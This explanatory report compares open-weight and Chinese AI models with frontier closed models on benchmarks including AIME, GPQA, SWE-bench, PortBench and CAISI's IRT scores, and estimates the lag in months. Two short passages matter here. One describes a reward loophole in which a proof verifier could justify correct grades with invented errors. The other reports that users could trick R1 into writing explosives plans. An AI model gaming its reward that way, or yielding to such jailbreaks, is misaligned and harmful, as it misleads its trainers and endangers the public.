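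These stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use. R1 scored barely higher than R1-Zero on AIME and four points lower on GPQA, although its rating on the programming contest site Codeforces rose from 1,444 to 2,029.

Training R1-Zero and R1 was cheap. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and R1 took roughly another 80 hours. Guo and colleagues put the total at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the much larger cost of training V3-Base and the cost of earlier experiments on a smaller model.

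DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six small models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, without any reinforcement learning. This technique, called distillation, made step-by-step reasoning possible on much smaller machines. DeepSeek (2025) reported that the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were on par with o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released alongside o1-preview. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, as many as GPT-2. R1's licence lets anyone train other models on its outputs.

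### R1's lag behind o1-preview and the full o1

| Test | o1-preview | o1, as announced in September | o1, December version | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | – | – | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | – | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
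| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | – | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |

The first two columns come from OpenAI's announcement and the last two from Guo and colleagues, who copied the December scores from OpenAI's reports because it was hard to use o1 from mainland China. So nobody ran all these models under the same conditions. The Codeforces ratings are especially hard to compare. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from November 2024, gives o1-preview a rating of 1,428, 170 points above OpenAI's own figure.

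AIME 2024 was also several months old when DeepSeek finished collecting V3's training text in July 2024. DeepSeek deleted passages that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview came out and 1.5 months after the full o1. OpenAI had already published the full o1's scores in September, which counts as a frontier demonstration, so the lag behind the full o1 is also 4.3 months. The 1.5 months is only how long OpenAI's customers had the full o1 before anyone could download a similar model.

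On November 20, 2.3 months after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek opened a chat service with a model called R1-Lite-Preview. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the model performed at o1-preview's level on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. It scored 52.5% on AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, but scored lower than o1-preview on GPQA. The service showed users the model's reasoning in real time, which OpenAI had refused to do.

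The lag was short except on GPQA. R1's 71.5% is slightly below even o1-preview's score, although R1-Zero, whose weights DeepSeek also published, did better. An updated R1 from May 2025 was clearly ahead, scoring 81.3% in an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Measured to that release, the lag was more than eight months.

DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harmful answers and rated the model's safety on its own as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. It rated R1's safety as superior only when the model was used with a separate risk control system, which people who download the weights don't have to use. Guo and colleagues warned that users could trick R1 into writing plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable.

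### Why the ability spread so fast

The method was simple once people knew that it worked. OpenAI hadn't published the details, but it had announced that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning kept improving results as developers added computation. A rival could then commit people and machines to the approach with much less risk of wasting them. GPT-3 had a similar effect on DeepMind earlier. DeepSeek was also well prepared, since its researchers had published GRPO earlier in 2024 and it had a strong new base model.

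The other reason is that a computer can check whether an answer in mathematics or code is right. Science News contrasts this with training a chatbot to suit human preferences, which are subjective. Automatic checking meant that DeepSeek didn't have to pay experts to write out solutions or, in principle, learn from a stronger model. Hiding o1's reasoning therefore probably gained OpenAI little time, unless the allegations that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models are true.

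R1's results fit this explanation. R1 roughly doubled V3's AIME score, from 39.2% to 79.8%, but gained only about seven points on SWE-bench Verified, from 42.0% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking a fix takes so long. They also left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

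After R1, developers no longer had to work out the method. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential" among people doing reinforcement learning on language models. But open-weight developers still took 9.4 months to match the next big step, OpenAI's o3, on the ECI.

### From final answers to proofs

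The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, requires complete proofs. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points at that year's contest, enough for a gold medal. The same month, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) described a procedure that could work with different models and reached gold by checking and revising proofs. Some of the ability therefore came from how people used the models.

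DeepSeek matched the result about four months later. On November 27 it published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 under a permissive licence (Willison, 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*). *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest.

To train it, they had to replace R1's answer-checking program with something that could judge proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A sound proof got 1, one with minor gaps 0.5 and a fatally flawed one 0. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these grades. If the true grade is $s$ and the verifier predicts $s'$, its reward is

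$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right grade but justify the grade with errors that weren't there. The researchers therefore trained a third model to check whether the errors the verifier listed were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. The third model's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

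The researchers then used the verifier to grade proofs while training the model that wrote them. That model also had to assess its own work. The proof counted for 76% of its reward, and the honesty and accuracy of the assessment counted for 24%. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the errors that held up on review to train it further. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human graders.

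For the contest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the top human score was 90.

DeepSeek's results don't perfectly match those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The IMO problems had been public for four months when DeepSeek reported its results, and its own experts graded the proofs. On a separate set of 60 proof problems designed by Google DeepMind's researchers, the model beat Google's gold-medal system on the easier half but was only competitive on the harder half. Still, the lag of about four months for proofs is as short as the lag for o1, even though proofs are much harder to check.

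By the 2026 contest, a gold medal no longer distinguished frontier developers from those following them. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 points, and that RedNote promised to publish the model but gave no date. The software company Cline ran eight models on the same problems and had the proofs graded blind. Its report, *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, says that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 30 points, one above the cutoff for gold. The run cost about 1/140 as much as one with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A single run this close to the cutoff is weak evidence that the model can reliably score gold, but it suggests that the ability had become cheap.

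Nvidia released its own recipe for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, using its Nemotron 3 models, on September 9, 2026. *英伟达开源 IMO 金牌配方* (郑, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the recipe searches for proofs over several rounds with three sets of weights and needs 1.5 terabytes of graphics memory, far more than any home computer has.

### Harder mathematics and private puzzles

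FrontierMath, a set of math problems that Epoch AI commissioned with funding from OpenAI, is much harder than school contests. Our World in Data notes that many of the problems would take specialists hours or days to solve, that a model gets a point only for a correct final answer, and that only 12 problems are public. The hardest problems, called Tier 4, are in a separate set.

Open-weight models started far behind on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 problems in a single run. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved one, and according to AIgazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*, no other Chinese open-weight model had solved any. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about 39%, but The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that some models from OpenAI and Anthropic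 were already close to 90%.

The tests that Moonshot chose to publish gave a very different impression. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of those 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which might have inflated its scores. GPT-5 Pro's results showed little sign of this. It solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI can't see. Anthropic's high scores also suggest that the gap on this test is real. Since a program can grade FrontierMath answers, automatic checking evidently isn't enough to keep the lag short. Guo and colleagues also listed hard questions and plenty of computation as requirements, and research-level questions are scarce.

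CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered mathematics and abstract reasoning. The first three tests in the table are mathematics competitions. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. CAISI used the semi-private set, whose puzzles are unpublished, though a few outside organizations may have seen them.

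| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

On the mathematics competitions, CAISI (2026) found that the open-weight model scored within three points of GPT-5.5 and slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. These tests were more informative in 2025, when scores were further from 100%. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot released three months after GPT-5, scored higher than GPT-5 on SMT 2025 (93.1% against 91.8%) but lower on OTIS-AIME 2025 (84.3% against 91.9%).

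On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 and 17 behind Opus 4.6. The mathematics scores could hide a gap like this if they are close to the maximum, or if the model had extra training on competition problems, which are plentiful and easy to grade. The gap was smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, where Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the three best open-weight models at 34 to 36% in April, and GPT-5.5 at 44%.

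CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores don't show when a closed model first reached 46%, so they give only a minimum lag. Opus 4.6, released about two months before V4 Pro, scored well above 46%, so the lag was at least about two months and may have been considerably longer.

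## DeepSeek V4 Pro: estimates from two to eight months for one model

DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On the tests that DeepSeek published, the model looked about two months behind the frontier. CAISI tested it the same month and put it about eight months behind. The estimates differ mainly because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro did much worse than the leading American models on three tests that DeepSeek's report didn't include.

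| Basis of the estimate | Closest closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published tests, as CAISI read them | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

### DeepSeek's own estimate

The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results, which put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released 2.6 and 1.6 months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), suggested a longer lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". In that passage, which Willison quotes, DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek also acknowledged in the report that the model trailed Gemini 3.1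 Pro in general world knowledge.

The estimates of two months and three to six months differ mostly because the lower one counts nearly matching a newer model as matching it. The models V4 Pro had passed, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were 4.4 and 5.2 months old.

The Artificial Analysis figure of 2.2 months comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* and is the shortest lag it reports for any leading open model. The Artificial Analysis index combines about ten tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls it the most popular benchmark for comparing open and closed models.

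### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI gave V4 Pro nine tests in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To turn the results into one number, it used the simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter model. Each AI model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

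$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 tests, including some older ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and did the same for the tests within each domain.

The formula makes it easy to compare two models. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta-\delta}$. If two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which an extra 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are higher by a factor of

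$$3^{460/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

| Model | CAISI score, with 95% interval | Odds relative to V4 Pro | Chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 | 12.5 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.0 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.8 | 43% |

The factor of 12.5 is approximate. In a July report, CAISI described 400 points as a tenfold increase in the odds, which would make the factor about 14. Either factor applies to single tasks. Whole tests show smaller differences because they include tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and research-level science problems, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 74%, so the odds differ by a factor of only 1.3. On CAISI's cyber test, they differ by a factor of five. The one-parameter model assumes that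 a given difference in ability has the same effect on every task, so a single score can't show how unevenly V4 Pro's weaknesses are spread.

The closest frontier model to V4 Pro on this scale was GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro. CAISI also drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models, and these were roughly eight months apart too.

A faulty installation is unlikely to explain the result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on machines it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and the model's highest reasoning level, which DeepSeek also used in its main comparison. As a check, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond.

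### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing that American models are ahead, so readers might suspect it of picking tests that V4 Pro does badly on. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and didn't select any based on results. DeepSeek gave no such assurance about the tests it chose.

Committing to a set of tests in advance prevents cherry-picking, but it doesn't make the set balanced. The three tests missing from DeepSeek's report were ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, a software test that CAISI built. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test that V4 Pro took, and CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only cyber test. Because the five domains have equal weight, each of these two tests counts for about a fifth of the total, and PortBench counts for about a tenth. So about half of V4 Pro's score depends on three tests,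 while its excellent results on three mathematics competitions together count for a fifth. CAISI also estimated the cyber score from only some of the tasks.

Weighting the domains differently could have produced a very different lag from the same data. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions and on FrontierScience (74% against 72%), and was one point behind it on GPQA Diamond. On mathematics and science alone, it was about level with a model 2.6 months older. CAISI's eight months is a reasonable estimate for someone who cares equally about all five domains, but few people do. The cyber results are more relevant to someone worried mainly about attacks on software. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI's tests placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which makes it between five and eight and a half months behind.

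CAISI also limited how much text the models could read and write on its software and cyber tasks. The limits were the same for every model, but they could lower the score of a model that needs more steps to reach an answer. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and that such limits are one likely reason.

### The cost comparison

The cost of a substitute affects how many people can use it. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small models, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. At the developers' list prices, V4 Pro cost more per million tokens of new input ($1.74, compared with $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini) but less per million tokens of output ($3.48, compared with $4.50).

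CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost significantly more per token. The two models' overall scores, 800 and 749, are also close. Readers who consider V4 Pro a rival to Opus 4.6 may object to this choice, since they would want to know how much cheaper V4 Pro was than Opus 4.6.

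This rule makes sense for a customer looking for the cheapest adequate model, but it excludes the expensive models from the comparison. The result therefore doesn't measure how much people save by switching from a leading closed model to V4 Pro. The comparison also includes only tasks that both models solved and leaves out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons.

### Public and held-out tests

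CAISI describes two of its nine tests, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, as held-out and uncontaminated. V4 Pro was far behind on both. This fits the suspicion that open-weight developers do better on public tests partly because they train for them. But V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so whether a test is private seems to explain only part of the gap. V4 Pro was also weaker at unfamiliar puzzles and at some long tasks with tools than at answering exam questions.

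A larger comparison is the 2026 analysis of 17 tests, which found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. For each test, the researchers set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open model to do so. They assigned each result to the open model's release date. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. This gave about 110 measurements from eight private and nine public tests.

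Some tests lacked results for some important models, so the researchers needed judgements about whether a given model was really the first to cross a threshold. They left most of these to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled it in some cases, always to accept measurements it had rejected.

The private tests may also overstate the lag. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to its developer's servers. If the developer learned from them, closed models would cross thresholds too early. OpenAI also has access to many of the FrontierMath problems. Open models may score too low, because evaluators often run them through outside hosting companies to keep the questions confidential, and those hosts may be badly configured. CAISI avoided this by hosting V4 Pro itself. These problems probably don't explain a difference of four months, but the true lag on fresh tasks could be somewhat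 below 8 to 10 months.

Lambert explains how a follower can do well on popular tests without copying their questions. Developers now train models in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy them later for much less. Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis index for which someone can build a similar environment. Models trained this way gain real skill, but it may not carry over to other work.

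He thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones, but calls it naive to attribute their success to that alone. He says open models are very far behind on some tests, including ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, but unexpectedly strong on many other obscure tests.

### How Epoch AI averages the lag

Epoch AI estimates an average lag rather than the lag of a single model. Its May 2026 table lists V4 Pro without an ECI score, which Epoch AI gives only to models with enough public test results. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is the leading open-weight model in that table.

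For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. These counts averaged four months.

Epoch AI used a method called the bootstrap to decide what counts as significantly better. It repeatedly drew a new set of test results at random from the existing ones, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated every model's ECI score each time. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up. It always compared two scores from the same repetition, since a set of results that raises one model's score may also raise the other's.

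This standard is generous to open models, because one that loses in 94% of the repetitions still counts as level. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average to six months, which seems the better single estimate. The average gap of 8 ECI points supports it. The frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. The four-month figure is more useful for estimating how soon an open model might plausibly have caught up.

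Averaging over days also gives longer lags than measuring only when a new open model comes out. On the day of its release, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind, counted from when the frontier first exceeded its score. No open model in the table overtook it in the next five weeks, so by May 28 the lag had grown to 6.3 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag only on days when an open model sets a new record, which is one reason its figures are short.

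The estimated lag for a single release is also very sensitive to small changes in the scores. In the May table, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5, which put it eight months behind when it was released in April, counting from when the frontier first exceeded its score. The September recalculation moved it just above GPT-5 Pro and cut the lag to less than five months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 points since January 2023. The new average lag of four months is slightly longer, but it covers only a five-month period, so a single early or late release could change it considerably.

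### The lag between China and the United States

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, more than twice the three-month average lag it found for open-weight models. The two averages differ even though nearly all the leading Chinese models up to the end of 2025 were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. The Chinese lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3.

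Part of the difference comes from Meta, whose Llama models were often the best open-weight ones until mid-2024. They count towards the open-weight average but not the Chinese one. In the analysis of 17 tests, too, counting only Chinese open models made the lag notably longer before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, but left it almost unchanged after that.

The definition of a tie probably matters too. In its comparison of countries, Epoch AI counted two models as tied if their scores were within one point. The bootstrap is more lenient, because the uncertainty range for a single model is often about ten points wide. If Epoch AI used a similarly lenient test for its October 2025 estimate, the open-weight lag would be considerably shorter.

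The seven-month average lies near the top of the range of estimates for V4 Pro. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months is broadly consistent with that average. The article concludes that V4 gives no evidence of a shrinking gap and that the gap may even be widening.

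### GLM-5.2: six months on different tests

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, less than two months after V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out 6.2 months earlier. That lag looks about two months shorter than V4 Pro's.

But CAISI had changed the tests. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning and one of V4 Pro's weakest results, without explaining why. It also added a second cyber test, ExploitBench, but reported no V4 Pro score for it. On the seven non-cyber tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro, and lower on two of them. On the cyber test they both took, CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Some of the apparent progress from eight months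 to six may therefore come from the new mix of tests.

Small choices in running the tests also affected the scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and without it scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower.

Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 were also more favorable than the independent results. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench test.

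### Whether the lag is shrinking

*How far behind is open-source AI?* shows open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. People who say that open models are catching up often cite this index. Dborin (2026), who co-founded the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag in *Prediction* and found that it would reach zero in December 2026. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate tests that Artificial Analysis reports, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. He noted that a large part of the total improvement had come from coding.

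In the analysis of 17 tests, by contrast, the lag has grown since R1's release in January 2025. This differs from the trend in the Artificial Analysis series largely because the two start at different points. DeepSeek-V3 came out when OpenAI's first reasoning models had just pulled ahead, and R1 closed most of that gap less than a month later. A trend that starts with V3 therefore tends to show the lag shrinking, while one that starts with R1 tends to show it growing.

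Reports of a narrowing gap in scores don't establish how many months Chinese models lag either. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures in which Chinese models trailed US ones by 10 to 15% on average over the previous 12 months, by 9% in May 2026 and by 6% in June. By October the gap was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising. They also shrink when the leaders approach the maximum score on a test, even if followers are no quicker to match them.

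The estimates below are all in months, but they come from different tests and methods.

| Date or period | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| January to May 2026 | Open and closed models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
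| April 2026 | V4 Pro on nine tests (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on nine partly different tests (CAISI) | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag in September at about 4.4 months, using data from the research organization METR on the length of tasks models can complete. It also reports that the best open model was five points behind the best closed model on the ECI on September 1, which is a little over four months at the frontier's recent pace. Both figures are close to the one for Kimi K3.

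Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on October 23 that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 on the ECI, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place above them. Kimi K3 had scored 157.33 in the September data. Unless a newer open model had since scored several points higher, the gap in points was back to nearly nine or more.

The newest estimate, from December 3, 2026, is by Raschka (2026), who measured in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so the better of the two still lagged by about three months on Dborin's predicted date. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026) had warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind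 because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not show such a widening yet.

The overall lag has probably been roughly stable since early 2025, at about three to six months on indexes made up mostly of public tests. It may have shortened a little during 2026. On one of these indexes, the lag was 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 in January, 5.0 months for Kimi K2.6 in April and 4.4 months for Kimi K3 in July. But recalculating that index changed GLM-5.1's estimated lag by more than three months, so a decline of about one month could easily be noise. It is also unclear whether the decline extends to unfamiliar tasks, where V4 Pro did worst. Finding out would require giving V4 Pro and the newer open models the same private tests.

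## Coding agents: from short fixes to long projects

Open-weight models have caught up quickly at fixing single bugs and more slowly at long programming projects. They reached 50%, 70% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of bug fixing, about three to six months after closed models, according to developers' own scores. V4 Pro scored just over half as high as GPT-5.5 on a private test in which an agent must rewrite a whole program.

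A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it act on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code is a well-known scaffold. The model requests an action, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running the code. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. This continues until the model indicates that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or text. A score measures the model and scaffold together, because the scaffold controls what the model sees and how long it may work.

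### What the tests measure

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified is a real issue reported in one of 12 public software projects. The agent gets the project's code and the report, and evaluators run tests on the changed code. CAISI uses 489 of these problems. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, criticizes the benchmark for relying heavily on one project, the web framework Django.

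Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job to complete with it. It has gone through several versions, each harder than the last, as models approached the maximum score. FrontierSWE consists of larger engineering projects and ranks agents against one another.

In PortBench, CAISI's private test, the agent receives a working command-line program in one language and must rewrite it in another. Its score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes, so the agent has to reproduce behaviour that nobody has specified.

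### Three thresholds on SWE-bench Verified

The scores in this table are the developers' own, for a single attempt at each problem.

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (62.3%), February 24, 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 (57.6%), May 28, 2025 | 3.1 |
| 70% | Claude Opus 4 (72.5%), May 22, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (71.3%), November 6, 2025 | 5.5 |
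| 80% | Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9%), November 24, 2025 | MiniMax M2.5 (80.2%), February 2026 | about 3 |

A less well-known open-weight model may have crossed a threshold earlier, which would shorten the lag. Counting from announcements instead of releases lengthens it. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3 in December 2024, which made o3 the first frontier model shown to pass both 50% and 70%. Counted from that date, the lags are 5.2 months for 50% and 10.5 months for 70%. But the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 69.1%, so customers had no model above 70% until May.

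By April 2026, the leading models had nearly the same scores on the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports 80.2% for the Kimi K2.6 model, 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 80.6%, according to the company blog Kimchi.

CAISI's own runs are less flattering to nearly everyone:

| Model | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
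| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 57.6% | 44.6% | 13 points |
| GPT-5 | about 75% | 63.0% | 12 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 56.2% | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% | 2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 74% | 7 points |

In 2025, GPT-5's score dropped almost as much as the Chinese models' scores did, so most of the difference between the developers' results and CAISI's probably came from CAISI's setup. But the lag depends on how the models rank, and Kimi K2 Thinking, the first open-weight model above 70% by its developer's account, scored ten points below Opus 4 (66.7%) when CAISI ran both. V4 Pro had passed Opus 4's score by April 2026. If CAISI's setup stayed comparable, open-weight models took between 5.5 and 11 months to match Opus 4, compared with 5.5 months by the developers' figures.

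In CAISI's June 2026 runs, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, still below the 80% threshold. GPT-5.5 had scored 81% and Claude Opus 4.8 87%.

### Why V4 Pro did so much worse on PortBench

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
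| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 34 points behind on PortBench. The difference is only partly due to scores bunching together near the top of a test, because the gap is also larger when measured in odds. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 times V4 Pro's on PortBench.

The most obvious explanation is training for public tests, since the SWE-bench projects and their fixes are on the internet and PortBench's tasks are not. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scores almost the same as V4 Pro on both tests, so the pattern isn't limited to Chinese or open-weight developers. OpenAI may also have trained its small model on tasks like those in SWE-bench, or weaker models in general may be able to fix a bug but not rewrite a program.

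Long tasks could separate models that look alike on short ones because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such tasks, while one that does so 96% of the time finishes 44%. These numbers are invented, and real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but a small difference in reliability can still become a large difference in results.

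Project length can't fully explain the 36-point gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on PortBench. FrontierSWE's projects are also long, yet GLM-5.2 scored 74.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 72.6% on it, according to AI Beat (2026). Something else about PortBench must matter, perhaps that it is private, that it tests translating programs, or the way CAISI ran it.

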